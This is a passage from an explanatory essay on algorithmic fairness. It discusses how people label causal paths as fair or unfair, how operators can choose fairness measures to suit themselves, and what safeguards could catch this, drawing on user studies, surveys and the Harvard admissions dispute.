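A more recent study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), gave people more time and more help. It analysed how 26 people without AI expertise assessed a model that rates applicants' credit. Each participant worked one-on-one with a researcher for nearly two hours. They chose the columns on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness measure for each, and set how much unfairness they would tolerate. They could consult causal graphs of the data and click on a column to highlight its arrows. The researchers reminded participants that the graphs might themselves reflect biases and let them choose whether to use them.

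Participants chose six columns on average, and 25 of the 26 included at least one that discrimination law does not protect. Fifteen chose the column showing whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which one of them dismissed as "just nonsense". Ten participants reordered their priorities after exploring the measures, mostly by moving one column up or down. A tool that records only a user's first answer would miss these changes.

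Nobody in this study labelled paths, but some of the measures amount to a judgement about them. One participant reasoned that an applicant's number of dependents "may affect other factors", and wanted to compare people who were alike in those factors. In a causal graph, such factors are mediators, and comparing only people with the same values for them excludes the influence that passes through them. This treats those paths as fair, which the participant may or may not have intended.

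The most popular measure, with 31 of 128 choices, was what Luo and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. It checks whether the model's prediction would stay the same if one column changed and all the others did not. Participants chose it to remove the influence of irrelevant columns, and it may do that well enough for a telephone number. For gender, it has the same weakness as the what-if query described earlier, because it ignores indirect paths. An interface that offers this measure should warn users about this, because many of them will want to catch indirect paths too.

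Luo and colleagues concluded from what participants said aloud that all of them understood the tasks. This is more encouraging than FairAware's test scores, but the conditions were much better because a researcher was on hand to answer questions. Nine participants still said the fairness measures took considerable time and effort to understand. Everyone had access to the causal graphs, so the study cannot show whether people would have chosen differently without them.

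### Design measures and the evidence for them

Interactive exploration has the best experimental support. Besides the Silva comparison, van Berkel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues on explanations of a university admissions algorithm. People scored higher on a test of understanding when they could interact with the explanation, and also when it revealed the algorithm's inner workings. Here too, people's sense of how well they understood did not always match their test results, because revealing the inner workings did not make them feel that they understood more.

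There is less evidence that simpler charts help users understand path effects. Nakao and colleagues first showed relationships between columns as Sankey diagrams, which use bands of varying width to connect the values in one column to those in another. Neither loan officers nor data scientists could follow them, so FairHIL uses stacked bars instead. It also lets users hide parts of the causal graph, which all 17 evaluators found useful. But nobody measured whether these changes improved understanding. The FairAware researchers warn that an interface that merely looks simple may increase people's confidence and reduce their effort to check what they think they know.

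They also recommend keeping explanations visible throughout a session instead of confining them to a tutorial. The evidence is mostly participants' comments. Several had to go back to the definitions, and one was confused by the what-if measure until a pop-up explained it. However, the 28 people who named the definitions page among the most helpful parts scored no higher on the test than everyone else (45.0% against 45.3%). Permanent explanations are easy to provide and people want them, but these figures don't show that they are enough.

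The FairAware researchers also propose building a short comprehension quiz into the work. Users might have to say, for instance, whether the fairness score would go up, go down or stay the same if one measure got worse, and anyone who got it wrong would see an explanation. The researchers also suggest that groups deciding on a fairness policy should give more weight to members who show that they understand the measures. The gap between how well people think they understand and how well they do when tested is good evidence that some check is needed beyond asking them whether they understand. The researchers did not test whether a quiz would improve anybody's decisions.

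Their own data also suggest that a multiple-choice quiz would misjudge many people. The test included two questions about the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a group receives suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Participants first chose a definition from a list and then explained the term in their own words, with the list still in view. These are the results from the first test:

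| | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right definition (40 people) | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Did not choose it (30 people) | 11 | 2 | 17 |

A tool that admitted only people who chose the right definition would have let in 16 who could not explain the term and excluded 11 who could explain it fully. Using such a quiz to decide whose opinion counts would be much riskier than using it to offer help, where the worst outcome is an unnecessary explanation.

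A check for a path-labelling tool would also need different questions, because knowing what an impact ratio is does not help users follow the arrows in a causal diagram. The tool could ask users to predict the result of a label before applying it. In the hiring example, a user who has marked the hours path as unfair and the other two as fair could estimate how much of the 12-point gap will remain. An answer of 7 would show that the user understands what the label does, while an answer of 0 would probably mean the user believes that one label removes all the bias. In that case, the tool could show the three paths again before changing any data.

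## Motivated choices and how to limit them

Someone who understands exactly what a path label does can choose the label that suits them. The hiring firm has reasons to call the hours path fair. Closing that path reduces accuracy more than closing the direct one, and managers who believe that long hours bring in revenue would expect to hire worse staff if it were closed. If a rejected applicant sued, a record that the firm itself considered the path unfair would also be awkward.

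The fair label is also easy to defend, because a user can describe almost any mediator as merit, with long hours showing commitment, experience showing skill, and an unbroken employment history showing reliability. *The Production of Merit*, an article in *Organization Science*, notes that researchers in several fields have long found merit to be multifaceted and complex in practice. The direct path is harder to defend this way, since few employers would call being a man a qualification. The temptation therefore mostly concerns indirect paths, which are the ones D-BIAS leaves to its user.

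In research summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people judging whether a hiring decision was fair relied more on a characteristic's relevance to the job than on whether the applicant could control it. Availability for overtime, for example, may matter for a job but be largely outside the control of someone who looks after a child or a sick relative. The researchers suggest that hiring makes people think about the success of the business, which may help them justify discriminatory decisions. The path gender → care → hours → score, from the earlier variant with caring duties, involves the same kind of characteristic, so a recruiter who considers only whether hours are relevant will probably call it fair.

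People can also have a motive to label paths unfair. A vendor that wants to advertise a small gender gap, for example, has a reason to call every path unfair, including paths its staff would accept on reflection.

An operator may privately think the hours path is unfair but label it fair to save money, which is a misuse of the tool. Another may have come to believe the path is fair because this would be convenient. Asking the second operator to be honest will not help, because they are not lying. Unlike some users in the previous section, neither operator has misread the graph.

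A firm can also openly keep an unfair path because it is profitable. Ghai and Mueller accept that users may debias only partially, "keeping certain unfair causal paths" intact, because of the trade-off between different measures. But a tool that offers only the labels "fair" and "unfair" gives such a firm a reason to label the path fair even if it thinks otherwise. A third label, "unfair but kept", would record the operator's opinion of the path separately from the firm's decision to keep it.

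### Making the gender gap worse on purpose

To demonstrate how someone could misuse D-BIAS, Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of two edges in the Adult Income data, gender → marital status and marital status → income. The share of women earning more than $50,000 fell from 12% to 1% (from about 107 of the 895 women in the sample to about 9), while the share of men rose from 31% to 38%. The gap grew from 19 percentage points to 37.

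Ghai and Mueller describe two forms of misuse. A user can ignore the unfair edges and leave the bias in the data, or introduce new bias by adding or strengthening unfair edges.

Added bias is fairly easy to catch because the tool displays the gap and the log marks the edges that the user strengthened. Some users could still offer a respectable explanation for strengthening an edge. Ghai and Mueller suggest, for instance, that an institution might strengthen education → income to reflect a policy of rewarding education. If the men in a dataset have more education than the women, this change may also widen the gender gap.

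Leaving an unfair edge alone is much harder to detect. Ghai and Mueller recommend "choosing the user responsibly" and add that an organization can check the logs and hold people responsible for what they did or failed to do. But the log displays changed edges, so it is equally empty whether someone recognized an unfair path and ignored it or examined the path carefully and found it fair.

### Choosing a definition to get a verdict

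Analysts face a similar temptation when they choose how to measure fairness. In p-hacking, a researcher tries different variables and methods until a result is statistically significant, then reports only that result. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe an equivalent for fairness. To get the desired result, an analyst can try different attributes with one measure or different measures with one attribute. Unlike most p-hackers, the analyst may want a result that is not significant, because a company usually hopes to find no evidence of discrimination.

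Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on American medical survey data to predict how much health care people would use. They then applied 12 fairness measures to race. Eight pointed to a bias against Black people and four to a bias against white people. An engineer could have published either conclusion by mentioning only the measures that supported it.

Varying the attributes works because of chance. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random attributes, none of which had anything to do with how well the model performed. Some attributes still showed a sizeable gap between groups. The usual protection is to demand stronger evidence when testing many attributes, which means using wider confidence intervals. In the medical data, this protection changed the results for race:

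| Measure | Difference between groups (percentage points) | Interval without correction | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

An interval that includes zero means that the difference could be due to chance. After the correction, only the difference in statistical parity remains significant. (Meding and Hagendorff write that the difference in error rate does, which does not match their figures.) The correction is statistically sound, but it gives a company another way to hide a racial gap, because the company can add dozens of irrelevant attributes to the analysis and correct for all of them.

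Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute over COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a useful score generally cannot satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff add that nobody can say whether either side chose its measure to mislead, which makes "hacking" a strong word. Both measures are reasonable, so choosing one is poor evidence of a motive.

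People can also end up with a flattering measure by accident. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) covers the many models that can fit the same data almost equally well. Someone can search these models for one that meets a fairness target without respecting the principle behind it, and a team can do the same unintentionally by tuning its model too closely to a single measure. Fairness scores can also change without switching models. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices. One model received very different fairness scores depending on the design and evaluation choices.

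Path labels leave more room for motivated choices than a list of 12 measures does. Suppose the hiring firm wants to delete gender from its formula and change nothing else. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's rules, the new formula passes with only one of the eight combinations of labels, the one that counts hours and experience as fair and the direct path as unfair. An operator who wants to keep the formula can choose those labels because they let it pass, without considering why women work shorter hours.

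### Experiments on redefined merit

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of decisions about employment and college admissions. The studies covered gender and race, and included people who favoured their own group and people who favoured another. Participants justified biased choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues call this reasoning casuistry, and argue that it lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

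The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported a related result in 2005. When evaluators considered male and female applicants for a stereotypically male job, such as police chief, they changed their minds about which qualities the job required, favouring those the man happened to have. They did not rate the woman's qualities lower than the man's. When evaluators committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

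Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the finding in *Creative destruction in science* and got different results. Their new experiment combined materials from the 2005 work and a 2007 follow-up, and had far more statistical power. Men slightly preferred the female candidates, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women had no consistent preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Of the 194 other scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

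Participants who had been in similar studies before were more likely to favour women. Tierney and colleagues suggest that some men overcorrected because they were afraid of looking sexist. The older theory also had some support, because men whose self-image had just been threatened no longer rated the women higher.

Another well-known result has reversed in the same way. An influential study found that science faculty were biased against hiring women. However, Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers who repeated the study, reports that three much larger experiments with nearly identical methods all found a bias against men. Those experiments did not test whether people redefined the criteria, but they are another reason not to assume that a motivated operator will always favour men.

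In both the 2005 and 2020 experiments, the people who considered themselves objective were the ones who adjusted the criteria, towards men in 2005 and towards women in 2020. An organization that follows Ghai and Mueller's advice to choose the tool's user responsibly should therefore give little weight to a candidate's assurance that they will be objective.

The new hiring experiment did not test whether committing to criteria in advance helps, but Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed a study that did. In that study, Charles Ebersole asked parents and people who intended to have children to evaluate research on home care and day care. Some participants had to say which of two research methods they considered more valid before they learned what studies using each method had found. The others saw the results straight away and tended to reject the method of any study that contradicted their beliefs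 about child care. This bias disappeared among the participants who had committed to a method in advance.

The bias in Ebersole's study came from people's existing beliefs rather than their wishes. Parents who relied on day care but thought home care was better for children favoured the research that supported home care, against their own interest. Commitment restrained the effect of these expectations, but the study could not show whether it also restrains wishful thinking. A recruiter who has always assumed that long hours mean dedication resembles these parents. A manager who would lose money if the hours path closed has a different motive, and the evidence for that case is still the 2005 experiment, which used a small sample.

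The hiring experiments all concern criteria for a job, and nobody in them labelled a causal path, so applying their results to path labels is an inference. It seems reasonable, because deciding that the hours path is fair is close to deciding that hours are a proper criterion. But the evaluators in 2005 could commit to their criteria without knowing anyone's gender. A tool's user cannot judge gender → hours → score without knowing that the path begins with gender, so the tool cannot hide that from them.

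### What each safeguard can catch

A tool could instead hide the consequences of a label until the user has chosen it. In the hiring example, the user would fix all three labels before seeing how many points each path carries, how much accuracy the firm would lose and which applicants would get the job. This would stop users from adjusting their labels to the results, knowingly or not. Meding and Hagendorff likewise recommend that analysts decide which attributes to examine before they look at the data, and that they justify their choice of fairness measure. In the longer run, Meding and Hagendorff would like researchers to preregister these choices by filing a plan before the study begins. A firm could similarly send its labels to an outside auditor before it runs the tool.

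Hiding the figures works less well with people who can guess them. A recruiter with ten years at the firm already knows that hours strongly affect its scores. The firm could also run the analysis privately, pick the labels it likes, and then present them as if it had chosen them in advance. To prevent this, the auditor would have to hold the data or receive the labels before the firm had access to the tool.

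Asking operators for written reasons may not prevent self-serving judgements. Participants in Norton and colleagues' work could justify their choices, and those justifications were part of the problem. An operator who wants the hours path to be fair will write that long hours show commitment, and may well believe it.

Reasons are more useful when another person can test them. Suppose the firm writes that it rewards long hours because its customers need someone available in the evening. This gives a reviewer much more to check than a reason like "commitment" does. The reviewer can check whether the applicants with long hours had worked in the evening, and whether the firm also rewards hours in jobs where men work fewer hours than women.

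Logs mainly help against deliberate misuse, and they would need more detail than Ghai and Mueller's log has. A better log would list every path the user saw and how they labeled it, including the paths they left alone. It would cover the correction stage, where a user can remove an inconvenient path by deleting one of its arrows and claiming it was a factual error. It would also keep abandoned attempts, because if a user tries six sets of labels and downloads the data from the most convenient one, the final version looks the same as if they had chosen those labels at once. But an honest user may also try six sets to learn how the tool works, so a record of the attempts does not prove a motive.

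Nobody can detect a self-serving belief from a log, because the person would have recorded the same label and reason if they had reached the belief impartially. A second person who labels the paths without seeing the first person's answers can sometimes expose it, but only if the two don't share the same interests. Two recruiters whose bonuses depend on the same sales figures, for example, may agree for the same bad reason. Disagreement between independent labellers is informative, but it doesn't show which of them is biased, or whether either is.

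Reporting the results under rival labels is useful even when nobody can tell why the operator chose a label. If the firm labels hours and experience fair and corrects only the direct penalty, the woman from the earlier example loses the job. A report could add that she would get it if either of the other two paths were labeled unfair. The firm can keep its labels, but it can no longer present its decision as the only result a fair analysis could give. This makes both misguided and dishonest labels visible, as long as the path is in the graph.

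With ten paths, a report on all 1,024 combinations of labels would be too long to be useful, so somebody has to select which alternatives to compare with the chosen labels. The operator shouldn't do this, because an operator who wants to keep the hours path could select only absurd alternatives, or extreme ones that make the choice look moderate. The second labeller could select them instead. The report could also change one disputed label at a time, although this would miss any decision that changes only when two paths are closed at the same time.

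Meding and Hagendorff see arguments for and against the equivalent practice for fairness measures. They argue that reporting every measure may be inappropriate, because the measures reflect different ideas of fairness and can contradict one another. But they also think a full list can reveal hidden moral assumptions and may serve the people affected by the decisions. If analysts publish every measure, they should explain why they dismissed some of the results. Meding and Hagendorff also worry that competing measures make fairness look relative.

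The worry applies to path labels too, but rival labels are easier to compare than rival measures. In the hiring example, every row divides the same 12 points among the same three paths, and the rows differ only in which paths somebody accepts. A reader can see that the dispute is about hours and ask the firm about them. It is much less obvious what two sides need to discuss when one measure compares error rates and the other compares what a score means.

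### Hiding effects or showing them

Fixing labels before the user sees any effects conflicts with much of the previous section, which recommended showing people the effects of a label. D-BIAS, for example, displays measures of accuracy, fairness and distortion next to the graph, and users can keep editing until they are satisfied with the result. This helps them notice mistakes, but it also lets them delete an edge, see the accuracy fall, and put the edge back.

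People can change their minds after seeing the results without being biased. The participants who reordered their priorities in Luo and colleagues' study may have learned something, and a tool that locked users' first answers would have prevented this along with any self-serving changes. Users may also notice an error in the graph only when an effect has an implausible size or the wrong sign.

A partial solution is to show users how a path works before showing them what closing it would change. The tool could begin with the causal graph and any evidence about the mechanism, such as whether women at the firm chose shorter hours or managers gave the long shifts to men. The user would label the paths and write down reasons before the tool showed the points, the loss of accuracy and the changed decisions. The user could still revise a label, but the tool would record both versions and the reason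 for the change.

A reviewer could then check whether the reason bears on the path's fairness. If the user labelled the hours path unfair and later learned that women at the firm had asked for shorter shifts, that is relevant to whether the path is fair. If the user learned only that closing the path would make the predictions less accurate, the firm may have a reason to keep it, but the user has learned nothing new about why women work fewer hours.

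The size of an effect is a harder case. Suppose the hours path carried 0.1 points instead of 5. D-BIAS would have to replace every applicant's hours with simulated values to remove this tiny influence, and a sensible user might decide against it. Under the usual two labels, the user would then have to call the path fair. An "unfair but kept" label would let the user leave the hours unchanged and still record the original judgement, so someone could revisit it if the effect grew.

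## Whether people and experts agree on which pathways are discriminatory

Having a second person label the same paths helps expose a motivated choice only if impartial people would usually agree. If two careful recruiters with nothing to gain often disagree about the hours path, a disagreement about it is poor evidence of anyone's motives, and what a tool removes from the data depends on who uses it.

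### Measuring agreement between two labellers

Suppose two recruiters label the same 20 causal paths without consulting each other:

| | Second recruiter: unfair | Second recruiter: fair |
|---|---|---|
| First recruiter: unfair | 8 | 3 |
| First recruiter: fair | 3 | 6 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 paths, or 70%. Two people who labelled paths at random would also agree on some of them, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Each recruiter called 11 paths unfair (55%) and 9 fair (45%). If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the paths. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

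κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.6 show substantial agreement, so 70% agreement is weaker than it sounds.

The recruiters would also have agreed on 70% of the paths if both had called 14 fair and they had split over the other 6 as before, but they would never have agreed that a path was unfair. Chance alone would then produce agreement on 74.5% of the paths, and kappa would fall to about −0.18.

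Kappa also depends on which paths a study includes. If the study added ten direct paths from other datasets and both recruiters called all ten unfair, kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.52, even though the recruiters would still disagree about the same paths as before. D-BIAS already treats direct paths as unfair, so a useful study would report agreement on indirect paths separately.

Disagreement about a single path can change who is hired. Suppose two recruiters at the hiring firm both accept the experience path and reject the direct one, but only one of them accepts the hours path. The woman who originally scored 48 gets 56 points under one recruiter's labels and 51 under the other's. Her rival has 54, so the recruiters would hire different people.

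No published study seems to have measured how far recruiters, clinicians or other domain experts agree when they label causal paths as fair or unfair. FairAware compared how well HR staff and job seekers understood a dashboard. Groups that used FairPlay reached different outcomes, but they did so by negotiating. The evidence below is therefore indirect and comes from people who judged something similar to a path.

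The missing study should ask each expert to label the paths twice, to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. In the second round, the researchers would give everyone the same facts about each path. Suppose four of the six disputes then disappeared, leaving one path that only the first recruiter called unfair and one that only the second did. If each recruiter still called 11 paths unfair, kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.80, and the two remaining disputes would probably be about values.

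### Judging a defendant's characteristics

The closest thing to such a study is a survey about bail, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018). Its 576 American respondents were told that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide whom to release before trial. The program was COMPAS. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information about a defendant. Of these respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the US census.

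The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers. The consensus score is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over unfair, neutral and fair.

| Information about the defendant | Unfair | Fair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 95% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 3% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 68% | 0.28 |
| Stability of job and housing | 29% | 62% | 0.20 |
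| Personality | 44% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 64% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 26% | 0.27 |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% | 0.29 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 21% | 0.29 |

People agreed strongly about two of the ten. The consensus score is strict, giving a 71% majority only 0.29. Even so, a tool that followed one randomly chosen respondent on education would go against the majority more than a quarter of the time.

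To find out why people disagreed, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked about eight properties of each of the ten kinds of information. Consensus on each of three properties, reliability, relevance and privacy, was above 0.5 for at least some kinds. Consensus on the other five, which mostly concerned causes, was below 0.5 for all ten kinds. These five included whether a characteristic could lead a defendant to breach bail and whether the defendant could change it by choice. Consensus was lowest, below 0.2, on whether belonging to a legally protected group could cause the characteristic and on whether using it could harm such groups.

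Answering these questions is close to drawing a causal graph. Respondents had to judge whether members of a protected group are more likely to live in unsafe neighbourhoods because of their group, which is the first arrow of an indirect path, and whether living in an unsafe neighbourhood makes people breach bail, which is a later arrow. They disagreed about both, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that getting people to accept a single causal graph would be a serious challenge.

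Their more hopeful finding is that people who rated the eight properties similarly also seemed to agree on fairness. Given only a person's ratings of the properties, a single statistical model predicted whether that person would call the information fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the census-like panel. Always guessing "fair" for the Mechanical Turk workers, with neutral answers counted as fair, would have been right about 57% of the time. One model could not have done so well if people had weighed the properties very differently. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that most disagreement about fairness comes from disagreement about the properties, and hope that better data could resolve some of it.

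This inference is weaker than it looks, because relevance was by far the most influential property. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing a breach of bail. Relevance is only partly a factual matter. Someone who thinks it wrong to hold a person's school grades against them may well call the grades irrelevant for that reason, and the model would then be predicting one moral judgement from another. The model was also wrong about a third of the time when people gave a rating of 3 or 4, where the hard cases are likely to be.

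Another problem with applying the survey to path labels is that respondents judged information in general, while someone labelling paths from race has to judge race's effect on that information. Whether respondents thought group membership could cause a characteristic had no significant effect on whether they thought the characteristic was fair to use. A person can accept criminal history as a basis for bail decisions while objecting to the part of it that comes from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. Nearly everyone in the survey accepted criminal history, yet in the COMPAS examples discussed earlier, researchers gave the path from race through prior convictions opposite labels.

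People can also agree on a broad category but disagree about its details. Mitchell and colleagues mention a pretrial tool whose developers, to make it fairer, stopped counting missed court dates older than a certain age. Two people who both accept the use of criminal history might disagree about whether to count a ten-year-old conviction.

The Mechanical Turk workers were better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole, and they agreed with one another more than members of the census-like panel did. If a firm's recruiters have similar backgrounds, they might also label paths consistently, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the labels are uncontroversial.

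### Agreeing on a single arrow

People might agree more about causes if they had written instructions and a narrower question. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) reports such an exercise with financial data. Three annotators independently judged 781 pairs of an action and a state it might affect, using a written rubric to mark the action as a direct cause, not a direct cause, or uncertain. They disagreed on 281 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.60.

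The annotators, who were answering a purely factual question, agreed more than the two imaginary recruiters did. But they found it much easier to agree that an arrow was absent than that it was present. They were unanimous on 347 of the 429 pairs that were finally labelled "not direct" (81%), but on only 95 of the 222 finally labelled "direct" (43%). An indirect causal path needs at least two arrows, and somebody has to believe that each one is present. If unanimity on one arrow were independent of unanimity on the next, the annotators would have agreed unanimously on both arrows of a two-arrow path only about 18% of the time (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

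A financial expert settled about 250 of the disputes and wrote principles for settling the rest. This produced one set of labels, but other financial experts might have ruled differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also recommends using domain experts to correct graphs inferred from data, and warns that the experts may disagree.

### Beliefs about why groups differ

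If people label paths according to what they think caused a difference, then changing their beliefs about the cause should change their labels. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested a version of this idea with 85 people, most of whom knew a fair amount about machine learning. Participants read about a hospital's system for detecting cancer in patients of two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

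- one that was right 88% of the time for both races;
- one that was right 83% of the time for both;
- one that was right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants knew nothing about them, people preferred systems that treated the races equally. When the separate models differed, the system that kept the difference received the highest average rating. This is surprising because another system was just as good for Race A and better for Race B, though the preference over that system was statistically weak. Participants may have doubted that anyone could build the better system, or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, they may have used the separate models as a reference point.

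The researchers varied how much training data each race had. When the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much data, participants had no significant preference among the three systems. When it had less data, a shortage could not explain the other race's worse results, and participants more clearly favoured keeping the difference in accuracy. They apparently excused a gap more readily if it came from a harder medical problem than if it came from poor data collection.

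Two recruiters with identical values could label the hours path differently for the same kind of reason. But Tong and colleagues gave participants only figures and left them to guess what had caused the gap. They also reported average ratings, which can shift in a sensible direction while individuals still disagree. The participants were also an unusually selected group. Of the 380 people who started the survey, the researchers kept only those who finished it, took long enough and answered repeated questions consistently.

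### Corrections that look like favouritism

People may agree that a path is unfair and still object to how a tool corrects for it. Chiappa and Gillam's correction, described earlier, gives a score of 67 to a woman who works 38 hours and has 12 years' experience, and 62 to a man with the same record. The extra 5 points compensate for the path through hours, but the man will see them as a bonus for being a woman.

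Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, studied how Americans react to bonuses of this kind. Their 1,193 participants read about an algorithm that recommended either applicants for interview or defendants for release on bail. In the version Lima and colleagues call fair, the algorithm treated people with similar records equally, whatever their group. In the discriminatory version, it favoured members of historically privileged groups, and in the affirmative version, it favoured members of groups that had suffered discrimination. Participants did not see the names "discriminatory" and "affirmative". A control group learned nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

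Liberals and conservatives both approved of the fair algorithm, but in the hiring study, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative one more. In the bail study, the significant division was by race. White participants rated the affirmative algorithm about as badly as the discriminatory one, while other participants rated it about as well as the fair one. Men and women did not differ significantly in either study.

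These divisions are modest. In the hiring study, the type of algorithm accounted for 14 to 19% of the variation in people's ratings, and political differences in how they reacted to each type accounted for another 2 or 3%.

Participants broadly agreed, in effect, that the direct path should not favour a privileged group, which supports D-BIAS's rule that a direct path is unfair. They disagreed about whether a decision-maker should offset disadvantages that arose elsewhere, which is close to what a user decides when labelling an indirect path. However, participants did not see any paths, and some people might accept a correction for shorter hours while rejecting a general preference for women.

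Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalized. Asked to name such groups, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities and 23% mentioned women or men. Liberals were more likely to name minorities and women in both studies, and in the bail study White participants were less likely to name racial minorities. Lima and colleagues also told some participants, in two paragraphs, that companies or courts had long discriminated against certain groups, but this had no significant effect on their ratings. Perhaps two impersonal paragraphs were too little to change anyone's mind. Or the disagreement may not be only about facts. People who accept that discrimination happened may still disagree about whether an employer today should make up for it, in which case more information about the past would not make their labels agree.

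The same paper summarizes an earlier child welfare study, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. Laypeople in that study preferred algorithms that made false positive and false negative rates equal across groups. This preference is about results, so it doesn't show which causes of a difference in referrals people would consider unfair. For example, a family's poverty might affect a risk score because poverty harms children or because poor families have more contact with the officials who report them.

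### Two economists and Harvard's personal rating

Experts can treat the same variable in opposite ways even when they analyse the same records. In 2014, the organization Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. The organization hired the economist Peter Arcidiacono to analyse six years of applications, and Harvard hired the economist David Card to do the same.

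Harvard's admissions officers give each applicant several ratings, including a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants with similar academic records. Card held this rating constant in his model, and Arcidiacono left it out of his.

The choice matters because race may affect admission through the personal rating. If a model includes the rating, its estimate of the effect of race omits any influence that passes through the rating. Without the rating, the estimate includes that influence, but it may also include the effect of any real differences between racial groups in the qualities the rating is supposed to measure.

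*Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports both versions of the model. The table shows the estimated effect of being Asian American instead of white on the chance of admission. The Asian American applicants in the data had about a 5% chance of admission.

| | Personal rating left out | Personal rating included |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono's model | −1.02 percentage points, significant | −0.54 percentage points, significant |
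| Card's model | Negative, significant | Slightly negative, not significant |

The economists' results differ even with the rating included because they also disagreed about other modeling choices. Card's model covered recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants with links to donors, who made up about 30% of the students Harvard admitted. Arcidiacono excluded them because he thought Harvard judged them by a different process. Card estimated each year separately and controlled for parents' occupations, while Arcidiacono combined the years and left occupations out because Harvard had recorded them inconsistently.

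Arcidiacono left out the personal rating because he believed race had influenced it. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, 22% of Asian Americans received one of the two best personal ratings, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African American applicants. The overall rating, in which Harvard openly considered race, had a similar pattern. The gap in personal ratings remained after he and his colleagues controlled for hundreds of other characteristics, and a similar analysis at the University of North Carolina found no such gap between Asian American and white applicants. Arcidiacono and colleagues warn that accepting the rating as a control would show institutions how to discriminate without detection, by inventing a rating that penalizes the group they want to exclude.

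In a report filed in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card replied that the rating was an important factor in admissions and that leaving it out "is not justified". The rating draws on essays and letters of recommendation, which the other data don't fully capture. Card also showed that teachers and school counsellors recommended Asian American applicants somewhat less strongly than white applicants. Among applicants with the second-best academic rating, 43% of white students had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans.

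The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, considered both approaches reasonable and looked at the results with and without the rating. In the model she preferred, which was mostly Card's, the penalty was significant only when the rating was left out. She accepted that nobody had fully explained the gap in personal ratings, and that unconscious bias among admissions officers might have contributed slightly. But she thought most of the gap came from recommendations, school achievements and other differences between applicants, and she ruled for Harvard in 2019. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld her findings in *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020). According to The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*, the court stressed the difference between race being correlated with the rating and race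 influencing it. The Supreme Court later took the case and held in 2023 that race-based affirmative action in college admissions was unconstitutional (Puelz, 2026, *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*).

Most of this dispute was factual. The economists disagreed about whether Harvard had marked down applicants' personalities because of race, and neither argued that doing so would be fair. The records could not settle this because they lacked the essays in a form that a model could use. Arcidiacono's evidence makes it hard to believe that race had no influence on the rating, but it does not establish that 1.02 points is the right estimate, since part of the gap in ratings may reflect what was in the essays and letters.

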